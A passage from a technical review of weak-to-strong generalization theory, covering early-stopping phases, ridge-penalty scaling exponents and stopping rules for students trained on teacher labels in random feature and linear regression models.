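$$T=\frac{\log m+\log(1/L_{\mathrm{TE}})}{\lambda_k},$$

where $m=d^a$ is the teacher's width. At this time $e^{-\lambda_kT}=L_{\mathrm{TE}}/m$, so the part of the teacher's useful component that the student has yet to learn is negligible next to the teacher's undershoot. The squared bias is $L_{\mathrm{TE}}^2$ times a factor close to 1. The variance is only of order $L_{\mathrm{TE}}^3$, up to logarithmic factors, because the student has copied very little of the teacher's noise. The student's error is therefore of order $L_{\mathrm{TE}}^2$, the lowest order that the general lower bound allows.

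This works for any $a$ above $k$, whereas the proof of Medvedev and colleagues requires a teacher with about $d^{2k}$ units. For a quadratic target in 32 dimensions, the two thresholds are about a thousand units and about a million. The earlier ReLU teacher had 256 units, or about $d^{1.6}$, which is between the thresholds of $d$ and $d^2$ for its linear target.

The two results also differ in the size of the gain. For $k=2$ and $a=5$, the 2025 bound gives a student error of order $d^{-4}$ or smaller, up to logarithms, while the formula gives $d^{-6}$. But the 2025 bound does not require universality, and it also applies when the dimension is fixed and only the width grows, where these powers of $d$ are uninformative.

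The same powers hold for other activations if the dot product $u\cdot x$ is first multiplied by $\sqrt d$, so that the activation's input has a typical size of 1. The activation can grow no faster than exponentially, and the kernel must contain the target's degree and at least one degree above $a$. The powers are the same because the share of a unit's squared length at each degree approaches a constant as $d$ grows. If this constant is not zero, the eigenvalue at degree $k$ is of order $d^{-k}$, and the errors depend only on the ratios between eigenvalues.

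The logistic sigmoid, for example, covers only the constant and odd degrees. With a fixed bias inside it, it covers every degree for all but a countable set of bias values. If the kernel lacks the target's degree, the teacher learns nothing and both errors stay at 1. A polynomial activation of degree below $a$ fails the other condition. Its kernel contains fewer directions than the teacher has units, so the teacher represents all of them exactly and has no noise for a student to remove.

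### Five phases

A student "stops at degree $j$" if it trains for a time $(2a-k)\log d/\lambda_j$, which for $j=k$ is the stopping time above. By then it has learned nearly everything the teacher's labels contain up to degree $j$, and little of the higher degrees. Oliveira and Paquette find five phases:

| Teacher width and stopping degree | Order of the student's error | Dominant term |
|---|---|---|
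| $a\le k$, any stop | 1 | bias |
| $a>k$, $\;j<k$ | 1 | bias |
| $a>k$, $\;k\le j\le(a+k)/2$ | $d^{-2(a-k)}$, or $L_{\mathrm{TE}}^2$ | bias |
| $a>k$, $\;(a+k)/2<j<a$ | $d^{-(3a-k-2j)}$ | variance |
| $a>k$, $\;j\ge a$ | $d^{-(a-k)}$, or $L_{\mathrm{TE}}$ | variance |

In the first phase, the teacher is too narrow to learn the target, so no stopping time helps. In the second, the student stops training too early to learn the target from the teacher, even if the teacher is excellent.

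From degree $k$ onward, the bias stays at the square of the teacher's error and only the variance changes. The variance is roughly $L_{\mathrm{TE}}$ times the share of the teacher's noise that the student has copied. Noise at degrees up to $j$ makes up a share of order $d^{-2(a-j)}$, so the variance is of order $d^{-(a-k)-2(a-j)}$. It exceeds the bias once $j$ passes $(a+k)/2$. At exactly that point, the student's error can have an extra factor of $(\log d)^2$. The final phase begins when the student reaches the degrees at the edge of the teacher's capacity, where most of the noise lies.

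Take a quadratic target and a teacher with $d^5$ units, so $k=2$, $a=5$ and the teacher's error is of order $d^{-3}$. ReLU kernels contain no degree 3 or 5, so the possible stops are these:

| Stop at degree | Training time | Squared bias | Variance | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $d^2\log d$ | 1 | $d^{-11}\log^2d$ | 1 |
| 2 | $d^3\log d$ | $d^{-6}$ | $d^{-9}\log^2d$ | $d^{-6}$ |
| 4 | $d^5\log d$ | $d^{-6}$ | $d^{-5}$ | $d^{-5}$ |
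| 6 | $d^7\log d$ | $d^{-6}$ | $d^{-3}$ | $d^{-3}$ |

At degree 2 the bias dominates, and the student's error is the square of the teacher's. At degree 4 the student has also copied the teacher's spurious degree-4 terms. The teacher fits degree 4 fairly well, because its $d^5$ units outnumber the roughly $d^4$ directions, and only a share of order $d^{-2}$ of its noise is in degree 4. That share is still enough to make the variance exceed the bias by a factor of $d$, so the student's error is the teacher's error to the power 5/3.

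Degree 6 has about $d^6$ directions, too many for this teacher. If training stops at degree 6, the student has copied a fixed share of the teacher's noise, so its error is of the same order as the teacher's. Working out the constant gives a student error of about 43% of the teacher's in very high dimensions, since the other 57% of the noise lies at degree 8 and above. Oliveira and Paquette don't count this as an improvement because they reserve the term weak-to-strong generalization for gains that grow as a power of $d$.

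The stopping time does not have to be precise. Between the stops at degrees 2 and 4, the variance grows with the square of the training time and becomes as large as the bias at a time of order $d^{4.5}$. The quadratic gain therefore lasts from about $d^3\log d$ to $d^{4.5}$, a window that widens as the dimension grows. These figures come only from the formula; the published simulations used $d^3$ units, and a teacher with $d^5$ units in 28 dimensions would have 17 million.

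### Targets with several degrees

If a target has components of several degrees, the teacher's and student's errors are each the sum of the model's errors on the components, weighted by each component's squared length. But training stops at the same time for all components, and the noise the teacher picks up while fitting one component can have the same degree as another.

Let $k_{\max}$ be the highest degree in the target. If $a>k_{\max}$ and the student stops at degree $k_{\max}$, its error is at most of order $d^{-(a-k_{\max})}L_{\mathrm{TE}}$ for any mixture. So when the teacher can represent every component, the student can always improve on it by a factor that grows with the dimension. Oliveira and Paquette state this bound for every stop between $k_{\max}$ and $a$, but for stops past $(a+k_{\max})/2$ the bound omits the variance. In the example above, the bound would give $d^{-6}$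 for the stop at degree 4, while their phase formula gives $d^{-5}$. With the variance included, a late stop at degree $j<a$ still reduces the error by a factor of order $d^{2(a-j)}$.

The student can also stop training before it reaches the highest degree. It then misses the components above the degree where it stops, so its error is at least their squared length. If it stops below $a$, the student gains a power of $d$ exactly when this squared length is negligible compared with the teacher's error.

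Two examples show what can go wrong when the target has a large degree-2 component and a degree-4 component of small squared length $w$.

In the first example the teacher has $d^3$ units and $w=c/d$ for some constant $c$. The teacher learns the degree-2 component with an error of order $1/d$. It learns almost nothing of the degree-4 component, because the number of degree-4 directions grows like $d^4$. Its total error is of order $1/d$ and goes to zero as the dimension grows, so by that measure it is a good teacher. The student can remove nearly all of the degree-2 error by stopping at degree 2. But the degree-4 component is almost absent from its labels, so its error stays near $w$ or above at every stopping time. For $c\approx0.071$ the two parts of the teacher's error are equal, and the best student has half the teacher's error, however large $d$ is. (This limit sets in slowly. In 100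 dimensions, according to the formula, the teacher can still form about an eighth of each degree-4 direction.)

In the second example the teacher has $d^5$ units and $w$ is of order $d^{-5}$. This teacher can represent both components, and its error is of order $d^{-3}$. With either component alone as the target, a well-timed student would reach the square of the teacher's error. For the mixture, the labels contain two kinds of degree-4 terms: the true component, with squared length close to $w$, and spurious terms from fitting the degree-2 component, with a squared length $A$ that is also of order $d^{-5}$. Both have the same eigenvalue, so the student learns them at the same speed. If it has learned a fraction $q$ of the degree-4 part of its labels, its error is approximately

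$$w(1-q)^2+A\,q^2,$$

which is never below $wA/(w+A)$. The best possible error is thus of order $d^{-5}$, or $L_{\mathrm{TE}}^{5/3}$, instead of the $d^{-6}$ that a quadratic gain would give.

Tuning the stopping time precisely helps little here. Stopping at degree 2 gives $q\approx0$ and an error of about $w$, while stopping at degree 4 gives $q\approx1$ and an error of about $A$. When $w=A$, the best choice is $q=\tfrac12$, which halves the error of either stop. For other values of $w$ and $A$, the best $q$ still leaves at least half the error of the better stop.

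A larger degree-4 component can reduce the exponent further, for a different reason. Suppose $w$ is of order $d^{-2}$ and the teacher again has $d^5$ units. The teacher's error is still of order $d^{-3}$. The teacher undershoots the degree-4 component by a fraction of order $1/d$, so the student's error is at least of order $d^{-2}\times d^{-2}=d^{-4}$ at any stopping time, and the exponent is 4/3. The exponent is lower because the teacher undershoots the degree-4 component by a much larger fraction than the other component, and the average of the squares of such unequal fractions is much larger than the square of their average.

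Oliveira and Paquette conclude that a student can suppress the teacher's variance but cannot recover what the teacher could not represent. They add that if the target has a component beyond the teacher's capacity, the student can improve on the teacher by at most a constant factor. This second claim is too strong in general, because the component may be tiny. If $w$ in the first example were of order $d^{-1.5}$, the teacher's error would still be of order $d^{-1}$, but a student that stops at degree 2 would reach an error of order $d^{-1.5}$. The unrepresented part sets a floor on the student's error, and the possible gain depends on how far this floor is below the teacher's error.

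### Choosing the time without true labels

These stopping times depend on the degree of the target, which is unknown when only the teacher's labels are available. The standard way to choose a stopping time is to track the error on held-out examples and stop when it begins to rise. This method fails in the random feature model if the held-out labels also come from the teacher. The student's squared distance from the teacher's function is $\sum_k e^{-2\lambda_kt}b_k^2$, which falls throughout training, so the held-out error never rises.

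Held-out labels with errors can be used to choose when to stop training if the errors are independent across examples. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner, 2024) finds that accuracy on a noisy validation set is often enough to choose a nearly optimal stopping time for classifiers. Memorizing random errors in the training set does not help a network predict new random errors. But a teacher's errors follow a fixed function of the input, so a student that learns them also reproduces them on new examples.

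Burns and colleagues measured the difference in language models. On their language tasks, stopping at the best point according to the true labels raised the PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end. Stopping according to the teacher's labels raised it by only about 5 points. Burns and colleagues call stopping on true labels cheating and do not consider it a valid method.

Statisticians have developed rules that need no held-out data at all. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, derive one for kernel gradient descent and prove that it achieves the best possible rates for several classes of kernels. *Early Stopping for Nonparametric Testing* (2018) reviews a rule of this type, which stops as soon as

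$$\frac1\eta<\frac{\sigma}{n}\sum_i\min\{1,\eta\hat\lambda_i\}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the accumulated training time, $\sigma$ the noise level, $n$ the number of examples and $\hat\lambda_i$ the kernel's eigenvalues on the sample. The rule does not involve the target, which is an advantage for a student. However, the right-hand side shrinks as $n$ grows, so with unlimited data the rule never stops training. Never stopping is correct for independent noise, which averages out over many examples, but a teacher's mistakes do not average out, so this student would end up with exactly the teacher's error.

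A more promising rule is the minimum discrepancy principle, used in *Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels* (Averyanov, 2020), which stops training once the training error falls to the noise level. The noise level of a teacher's labels is the teacher's error, so a student that had learned the target perfectly would have a training error equal to the teacher's error. If the teacher is an exact projection and the target's length is known, this error can be computed from the teacher's predictions alone.

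In the worked example with a million spurious directions, the misfit falls to the teacher's error of 0.0098 at about $t=4.6$. The student's error is then 0.0004, which is four times the minimum but only a twenty-fourth of the teacher's error. The factor of four is typical if the student has copied little noise by then. The teacher undershoots the target by $L_{\mathrm{TE}}$ and the student misses roughly another $L_{\mathrm{TE}}$, so the student's error is about $(2L_{\mathrm{TE}})^2 = 4L_{\mathrm{TE}}^2$. The rule also works with a bad estimate of the noise. If the teacher's error were estimated at half its real value, the student would train until about $t=3{,}400$ and still reach an error of 0.0009. However, Averyanov's proof is for ordinary regression and does not cover labels from a teacher.

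One can also watch how fast the student's predictions change. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) proposes Label Wave, a method that uses changes in a network's predictions on its training set to find the point where the network turns from fitting mostly correct labels to fitting wrong ones. Something similar but simpler happens in the worked example, where the predictions barely change after the student has learned the target and before it begins to copy the noise. But with several degrees there are several such pauses. A student with a quadratic target and a teacher with $d^5$ units slows down after degree 2 and again after degree 4, and the pauses alone do not show whether degree 4 contains any of the true signal.

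A second teacher with its own random units would help here. Its mistakes are independent of the first teacher's, so on average the student's error against its labels is a constant plus the squared distance to the average teacher. In the worked example this quantity is smallest near $t=10$, where the student's true error is almost at its minimum. The cost is another network trained on the true target. (With two teachers, one could also average their labels, which would halve the variance before the student even starts.)

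If some true labels are available, a few may be enough, since they only have to determine one number, the stopping time. *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* (2019) finds that, for classifiers, a stopping heuristic based on a small clean validation set works better than one based on a known noise rate. In the worked example, 100 true labels measure the student's error to within about 14% (one standard deviation). This is easily enough to distinguish good stopping times from bad ones, because their errors differ by far more.

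With ordinary label noise, stopping early is not always necessary. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyzes kernel classifiers trained with squared error, where a fixed fraction of the training labels are coin flips and the number of examples grows in proportion to the dimension. The linear part of the kernel learns the true rule, and the higher-order part lets the classifier fit individual random labels. If the linear part is too strong relative to the higher-order part, the test error reaches its minimum at a finite time and then rises. If it is weaker, the error falls until the classifier fits every label. At the boundary between these regimes, the fully trained classifier does better than a classifier with any other kernel in the family, stopped at any time. For a student with unlimited teacher labels, training to the end is never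 best, because fitting every label makes the student identical to its teacher.

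## Ridge penalties, finite data and the rate at which error falls

So far the teacher has had unlimited true labels, so its mistakes came only from its small width. True labels are usually scarce and noisy, so a teacher also makes mistakes by fitting the noise. A scaling law describes how fast the error falls as true labels are added. If the error with $n$ true labels is of order $n^{-c}$, then $c$ is the exponent of the law. With $c=\tfrac12$, a hundred times as many labels cut the error to a tenth, and with $c=1$ they cut it to a hundredth. If a student's exponent is larger than its teacher's, the student's relative advantage keeps growing with $n$.

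Wu and colleagues derive both exponents from their deterministic equivalent for two rounds of ridge regression. Here $n$ is the number of noisy true labels, and $n_s$ is the number of fresh inputs that the teacher labels for the student.

### Power laws for the kernel and the target

The exponents depend on how fast the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients shrink, and both are usually assumed to follow power laws. The $k$-th largest eigenvalue is $k^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$, and the target's squared coefficient along the $k$-th eigendirection is proportional to $k^{-(1+2\alpha r)}$. When $r$, called the smoothness of the target, is larger, more of the target lies in directions with large eigenvalues. The part of the target beyond the first $K$ directions has a squared length of order $K^{-2\alpha r}$.

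An infinitely wide network can represent the target with top-layer weights of finite total size if $r>\tfrac12$, but not otherwise.

This spectrum has no gaps, unlike that of ReLU units on the sphere, so there is no natural place for a student to stop.

### Effective capacity

A network with $n$ labels, $m$ units and ridge penalty $\rho$ fits only some of the eigendirections well. Their number is of order

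$$n^{z_t}=\min\left\{\left(\frac{n}{\rho}\right)^{1/\alpha},\;n,\;m\right\}.$$

The first entry comes from the penalty. Ridge regression learns direction $k$ well if its eigenvalue $k^{-\alpha}$ is above $\rho/n$, where $n$ is the number of true labels. This holds for the first $(n/\rho)^{1/\alpha}$ directions. The other two entries are the limits set by the number of labels and the width. The exponent $z_t$ is the teacher's effective capacity. The same formula gives the student's capacity $z_s$, using the student's own labels, width and penalty, and $z_s$ is also expressed as a power of $n$.

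Capacity affects the two parts of the error in opposite ways. In this section, as in the paper by Wu and colleagues, variance means the error that comes from label noise, and bias means the error that would remain with noiseless labels. (Earlier, the two terms referred to the random draw of the teacher's units. The spurious terms of a narrow teacher were variance there, but they count as bias here.)

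Take a very wide teacher and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Each direction the teacher fits picks up noise with a squared length of about $\sigma^2/n$, so the variance is of order $n^{z_t-1}$. The bias is the part of the target beyond the first $n^{z_t}$ directions, of order $n^{-2\alpha r z_t}$. More capacity lowers the bias and raises the variance. The two are of the same order at

$$z_t=\frac{1}{1+2\alpha r},\qquad\text{where the error is of order } n^{-2\alpha r/(1+2\alpha r)}.$$

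For $r>1$, these formulas hold with $r$ replaced by 1. A ridge penalty slightly shrinks the fit even along the strongest directions, and for very smooth targets this shrinkage dominates the bias.

Defilippis and colleagues proved these exponents for networks trained once on true labels. They also found the smallest width that achieves the best rate. For $\alpha=2$ and $r=\tfrac12$, this width is of order $n^{1/3}$, or about 100 units for a million labels. An earlier result by Rudi and Rosasco required $n^{2/3}$, or about 10,000 units.

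### Why the student needs less capacity than the teacher

A student whose capacity is at least as large as the teacher's cannot improve on the exponent at which the teacher's error falls. The student fits every direction that the teacher fits, and its variance is of the same order as the teacher's. Its bias is at least of the same order as the teacher's, because the labels do not contain what the teacher missed.

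If $z_s<z_t$, the student fits only the strongest $n^{z_s}$ directions and copies only the noise in those, which has a squared length of order $n^{z_s-1}$. The teacher's noise in the remaining directions does not disappear, however. A student with finitely many labels cannot fit these directions, so they act on it like ordinary label noise of variance $n^{z_t-1}$. This adds a term of order

$$n^{z_t-1}\cdot\frac{n^{z_s}}{n_s},$$

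which is small if the student has many more labels than directions to fit.

So the penalty or the width has to limit the student's capacity, and not the number of labels. Wu and colleagues do list students with a negligible penalty and few labels among those that improve the exponent, but this conflicts with their own formula. With $n_s=n^{z_s}$ the extra term is as large as the teacher's variance. (A gain without any penalty is still possible, as Zeinalpour and Najafi show for linear regression.)

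Lower capacity also costs the student part of the target. Whether it gains overall depends on what dominated the teacher's error.

### A teacher without a penalty

When $\alpha=2$, $r=\tfrac12$ and both networks are very wide, the bias at capacity $z$ is of order $n^{-2z}$ and the variance is of order $n^{z-1}$.

A teacher with no penalty has capacity $z_t=1$ and fits all $n$ labels exactly, including their noise. Its variance is of order $n^0$, and more labels do not reduce it because the teacher fits one more direction with each new label and fits that label's noise too. According to the formula, the error for $\alpha=2$ levels off at exactly $\sigma^2$.

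The student trains on $n$ labels from this teacher with penalty $n^{1/3}$. It fits about $(n/n^{1/3})^{1/2}=n^{1/3}$ directions, so $z_s=\tfrac13$. The bias, the variance and the extra term from the teacher's noise in the other directions are all of order $n^{-2/3}$. The student's error therefore falls at this rate, even though the teacher's error does not fall.

For a noise variance of 0.1 and a target of length 1, the formulas give these errors:

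| True labels | Teacher, no penalty | Student, penalty $n^{1/3}$ | Teacher, penalty $n^{1/3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.0064 | 0.0050 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.000065 | 0.000049 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.00000065 | 0.00000049 |

The last column gives the error of a teacher trained directly on the true labels with the student's penalty. This error falls at the same rate as the student's error and is about a quarter lower. The student here only applies a penalty that the teacher should have had.

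The student's error still falls as $n$ grows when its penalty is not the best one. With penalty $n^b$, for any $b$ between $-1$ and 1, the error is of order $n^{-c}$ with $c=\min\{1-b,\,(1+b)/2\}$. A constant penalty ($b=0$) gives $n^{-1/2}$, which is slower than the best rate, $n^{-2/3}$, reached at $b=1/3$.

The student also needs enough labels. With only $n^{0.8}$ labels, the extra term is larger and the best exponent drops from 0.67 to 0.53.

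These rates describe the formula for the student's error. The theorem proves that the formula is accurate to within a margin of order $n^{-1/2}$, which is larger than $n^{-2/3}$, so it does not establish the rate at which this particular student's actual error falls.

### Reducing the variance, reducing the bias

In the example, the student gains by reducing the variance. Wu and colleagues prove that whenever label noise dominates the teacher's error, some choice of width, penalty and number of labels gives the student a better exponent than the teacher's. With suitable choices and a wide enough teacher, the student reaches the best possible exponent.

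The student can also reduce the bias, under narrower conditions. Consider a teacher with few units. Its bias has a second part, the spurious terms that its units cannot cancel. For $r\ge\tfrac12$ these are of order

$$\frac{1}{m\,n^{(\alpha-1)z_t}} .$$

When $\alpha=2$, $r=1$ and the teacher has $n^{0.3}$ units, its capacity without a penalty is 0.3. The missing part of the target is of order $n^{-1.2}$, the variance is of order $n^{-0.7}$, and the spurious terms are of order $n^{-0.6}$, so the spurious terms dominate. A penalty would only make them larger, because it restrains the teacher weights that cancel them. The lowest achievable error at this width is therefore of order $n^{-0.6}$.

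A very wide student trained on $n$ of the teacher's labels with penalty $n^{0.6}$ has capacity $(1-0.6)/2=0.2$. The part of the target it misses is of order $n^{-0.8}$, the spurious terms it copies are of order $n^{-0.9}$, and its variance is of order $n^{-0.8}$. Its error is therefore of order $n^{-0.8}$, which is the best exponent for this spectrum and target. With a million labels, the two rates differ by a factor of about 16.

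This gain remains when the true labels are noiseless. The teacher's error is still of order $n^{-0.6}$, and the student's error with penalty $n^{4/7}$ is slightly smaller than before, of order $n^{-6/7}$, or about $n^{-0.86}$.

Bias reduction requires $r>\tfrac12$. For less smooth targets, the part of the target that the teacher misses is at least as large as the teacher's spurious terms, and a student with less capacity misses even more. The student must also be wider than the teacher, because its own random units add spurious terms of the same kind. If both networks are extremely wide, neither has appreciable spurious terms, and the student can reduce only variance.

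Wu and colleagues tested both routes in simulations with linear units. In the first case, label noise dominated and the teacher's error did not fall with more labels, but a well-tuned student still reached the best possible rate. In the second case, the true labels were noiseless, and two of three students had better exponents than their teacher. In the third case, the teacher had the optimal penalty, and no student improved on the teacher's exponent.

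### The optimally tuned teacher

The third simulation illustrates a general negative result. Wu and colleagues prove that the best exponent of any student, over all widths, penalties and numbers of teacher labels, equals the best exponent of any teacher:

$$\frac{2\alpha\min(r,1)}{1+2\alpha\min(r,1)} .$$

A student of a teacher with this exponent cannot improve on it.

If the student has at least the teacher's capacity, its bias and variance are at least of the same order as the teacher's. If it has less, its bias and variance trade off as the teacher's did, with $z_s$ in place of $z_t$, and the best balance gives the same exponent.

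For $r\le1$, another reason is that no method, whether or not it uses ridge regression, can guarantee a better exponent than $2\alpha r/(1+2\alpha r)$ from $n$ noisy labels for all targets of smoothness $r$, as Caponnetto and De Vito showed in 2007. This limit applies to a teacher and student together, because all their information about the target comes from the $n$ true labels and the student's fresh inputs add none. A second round of training can make better use of those labels than a badly tuned first round, but it cannot guarantee a better exponent.

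The result concerns only the exponent and leaves open whether a student of an optimally tuned teacher could gain a constant factor.

A penalty that is too large harms the student more than one that is too small. In the example with $\alpha=2$ and $r=\tfrac12$, a very wide teacher with penalty $n^{2/3}$ has capacity $\tfrac16$ and an error of order $n^{-1/3}$. Most of this error comes from the part of the target missing from the teacher's labels, which no student can recover from them. A teacher without a penalty is much less accurate, but its labels still contain most of the target, so its student can reach an error of order $n^{-2/3}$.

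### The same asymmetry in plain ridge regression

Moniri and Hassani found this asymmetry earlier in a simpler model. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, both networks are linear ridge regressions on the same Gaussian inputs, which have equal variance in every direction. The number of labels grows in proportion to the input dimension, so the errors approach fixed values and have no decay exponent to compare.

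The teacher's optimal ridge penalty is the noise variance times the ratio of input dimensions to true labels, when the training error is averaged over the examples. The student is never better than the teacher if the teacher's penalty is at or above this value. If the penalty is lower, whether the student is better depends on how many labels it has.

With more teacher labels than input dimensions, a student with a small enough positive penalty always beats an under-penalized teacher. With fewer labels than dimensions, the student loses some of what the teacher learned. It then wins only if the teacher's penalty is far enough below the optimum, and in general only for penalties within a certain range. (The condition printed in the theorem points the other way, but the paper's error formula gives this direction.)

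With 500 input dimensions, 2,000 true labels, 2,000 teacher labels, noise of variance 1 and a target of length 1, the paper's formulas give an error of 0.33 for a teacher without a penalty. A student with the optimal penalty reduces this to 0.26. A teacher with its optimal penalty, 0.25, would have had an error of 0.24.

All eigenvalues are equal in this model, so a student with unlimited labels can only scale the teacher's function down. This reduces the error here because noise has made the squared norm of the teacher's function larger than its inner product with the target. It would increase the error if the teacher were an exact projection of the target. With unlimited teacher labels, the best student computes 0.75 times the teacher's function and has error 0.25, which is still higher than the well-tuned teacher's error.

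Moniri and Hassani also describe a student that can beat an optimally tuned teacher. The student's penalty is weighted to be much weaker along one direction correlated with the target. In simulations with the optimal teacher penalty, the student beat the teacher for some student penalties when this correlation was high, but never when it was low. This is consistent with the negative result of Wu and colleagues, in which both networks have the same kernel, because a weighted penalty is equivalent to giving the student a different kernel that already contains information about the target.

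### Ridgeless regression and the exponent

The first result on scaling laws for students was negative. Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024), in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, study unpenalized linear regression with more features than labels. Unlike Wu and colleagues, they compare the student not with the teacher but with the same model trained on the same number of true labels, which is the ceiling in Burns and colleagues' PGR.

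The student can exceed this ceiling. Ildiz and colleagues calculate which linear teacher would give the best student if the teacher's coefficients could be chosen freely. This teacher exaggerates the target's coefficients in strong directions and understates them in weak ones. With $n$ labels and $\alpha=2$, the switch from exaggerating to understating occurs at about direction $0.64n$. The exaggeration compensates for shrinkage during the student's training. The understatement helps because the weak directions act mostly as noise for a student that cannot learn them. Even a teacher that matches the target exactly in the first $0.99n$ directions and sets the rest to zero gives a better student than the true labels do.

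This advantage is only a constant factor. For $\alpha=2$, $r=\tfrac12$ and noiseless labels, their formula implies that the best possible teacher lowers the student's error by 21% compared with true labels, whether $n$ is a thousand or a billion. Ildiz and colleagues prove that the error falls with the same exponent for the teacher's labels as for true labels, $2\alpha\min(r,1)$ in the notation used here. The proof assumes that label noise shrinks with $n$ at least as fast as the noiseless error.

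This is because a model trained on $n$ labels, without a penalty and with plenty of features, always has effective capacity 1, regardless of where the labels come from. It misses the part of the target beyond roughly the first $n$ directions, however good the labels are. The positive result of Wu and colleagues depends on a penalty or width that changes the capacity, and on a teacher that falls short of the best exponent.

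Ildiz and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50, a pretrained image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 image data set with labels from three small convolutional networks. The student was more accurate than its teacher each time but less accurate than the same classifier trained on true labels. The researchers attribute this lower accuracy to the teachers, which do not select features as the theory recommends.

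### A teacher whose width is fixed

The student models in Medvedev and colleagues and in Oliveira and Paquette reach errors close to the square of their teacher's error, and both papers describe the teacher as optimally trained. This seems to conflict with the result that no student improves on the error exponent of an optimally tuned teacher.

The optimally trained teacher has the best top weights for its width, but the width is fixed. With unlimited true labels, a wider teacher would be more accurate, and the data do not limit its width. The optimally tuned teacher of Wu and colleagues has both the best width and the best penalty. The teacher with $n^{0.3}$ units falls between the two, since no penalty improves it but its student still has a better exponent.

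That example is a form of early stopping. In both cases the student filters out spurious terms that come from having few units. A student that stops training at time $T$ has learned the directions with eigenvalues above about $1/T$, and a penalty of $n_s/T$ has roughly the same effect.

We can check the correspondence with the formula of Oliveira and Paquette. For $\alpha=2$ and $r=1$, a teacher with $m$ units and unlimited true labels has an error of order $m^{-2}$, and a very wide student stopped at the best time has an error of order $m^{-20/7}$. With $m=n^{0.3}$, these become $n^{-0.6}$ and $n^{-6/7}$, the same rates as for the penalized student with noiseless labels. The condition for a better exponent, $r>\tfrac12$, is also the same.

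In this example, the student's error is the teacher's error to the power $10/7$, or about 1.43, which is well below 2. Because the eigenvalues have no gap, the student begins to copy the spurious terms before it has finished learning the target.

A student with a fixed stopping time corresponds to one with a penalty that grows in proportion to the number of its labels, and such a penalty keeps its effect however many labels there are. Wu and colleagues find that with unlimited teacher labels the student's penalty becomes irrelevant and bias reduction is impossible. Their finding does not cover this case, because they keep the penalty at a fixed power of $n$ as the number of teacher labels goes to infinity, so the penalty per label vanishes.

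## Whether the student has to be the larger model

In most of the models described so far, the student was much wider than its teacher, but the student's gain also depended on early stopping or a ridge penalty.

A model can be "stronger" in three senses. It can have more units, which is how Oliveira and Paquette define strength. It can have more effective capacity because it is regularized less. Or it can have features that suit the target better.

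Which model counts as larger often depends on the definition. A very wide student that stops training early has more units than its teacher but is also more heavily regularized. In the ridge regression model of Wu and colleagues, a student improves on the exponent of its teacher's error only if its effective capacity is lower than the teacher's. If strength is measured by effective capacity, a student that achieves this improvement is the weaker model.

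### A student with the same features as its teacher

Zeinalpour and Najafi asked whether a student can outperform its teacher without any of these advantages. Their teacher and student are both linear functions of the same $p$ features. The teacher trains on $n$ noisy true labels, with $n<p$, so many coefficient vectors fit the labels exactly, and it takes the shortest one. The student does the same with $m$ fresh inputs that the teacher has labeled. Neither uses a penalty or early stopping.

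Let $\beta_T$ be the teacher's coefficient vector. Each label is the dot product of $\beta_T$ with one input, so any part of $\beta_T$ perpendicular to all $m$ inputs has no effect on the labels. The shortest vector that fits them leaves this part out:

$$\beta_S=P\beta_T,$$

where $P$ is the projection onto the space that the student's $m$ inputs span. If $m\ge p$, the inputs span the whole space and the student is an exact copy of the teacher. With fewer labels, it loses part of the teacher's function.

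The span of the inputs lies closer to the high-variance directions. Let $\ell_i$ be the average share of direction $i$ that the projection keeps. These shares add up to exactly $m$, each is below 1, and a lower-variance direction never has a larger share than a higher-variance one. A shortage of labels therefore acts like early stopping, but without a sharp boundary between the directions the student keeps and those it drops.

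With equal variances, every share is $m/p$ and nothing separates the target from the noise. The student's average error then works out to

$$\frac mp\,L_{\mathrm{TE}}+\Big(1-\frac mp\Big),$$

a weighted average of the teacher's error and 1, the error of always predicting zero. Zeinalpour and Najafi state that no gain is possible in this case. There is one exception: if the teacher's error is above 1, the student gains simply by being closer to zero.

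For unequal variances they assume a power law, in which direction $i$ has variance $i^{-\alpha}$ and all of the target's coefficients have a typical size of 1. The value $\alpha=2$ turns out to be critical. To see why, suppose that $m$ is large but much smaller than $p$. Most of the teacher's error is noise in directions too weak for the student to fit, so it acts on the student like label noise of variance $L_{\mathrm{TE}}$. An unpenalized student fits this noise, which adds $(\alpha-1)L_{\mathrm{TE}}$ to its error. The student also misses part of the target, at a cost of $c_\alpha m^{1-\alpha}$, where $c_\alpha$ depends only on $\alpha$. The student is better than the teacher if the sum of these two terms is below $L_{\mathrm{TE}}$, which requires $\alpha<2$ and

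$$m>\left(\frac{c_\alpha}{(2-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{TE}}}\right)^{1/(\alpha-1)} .$$

This agrees with the threshold that Zeinalpour and Najafi derive for low noise and a fixed number of teacher labels. If $m$ instead grows in proportion to $p$, the student gains at every ratio $m/p$ below 1 when $\alpha\le2$. For $\alpha$ between 2 and about 2.41, it gains only above a critical ratio. In this range with low noise, no fixed number of labels is enough for the student to gain.

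In a test of the formulas with 400 inputs, 200 true labels and noise of variance 0.5, the student began to win at about 17 teacher labels for $\alpha=1.8$ and about 38 for $\alpha=2.2$. The formulas had predicted 15 and 34.

The gain is modest. The formulas give an error of about 0.48 for the teacher with $\alpha=1.8$ and about 0.37 for its student with 100 labels. These errors are scaled so that always predicting zero has error 1. Neither would go to zero if all the sizes grew together, because both models keep fitting noise.

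With $\alpha=2.2$ and noise of variance 2, the student beat the teacher when trained on one or two labels, did worse with 3 to 29, and beat it again with more. The formulas give this teacher an error of about 2.7, so a student that is trained on one label and predicts almost zero is bound to do better.

A student with its teacher's features can gain much more if it also stops early. In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyze linear models trained by stochastic gradient descent, which here updates the weights once per example and never reuses an example. The target lies in a fixed number of strong directions. If teacher and student have the same features and $\alpha=2$, the paper's rates, up to logarithmic factors, are $N^{-0.5}$ for a teacher with $N$ true labels and $N^{-0.9}$ for a student that stops at the best time.

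### When the student does need more units

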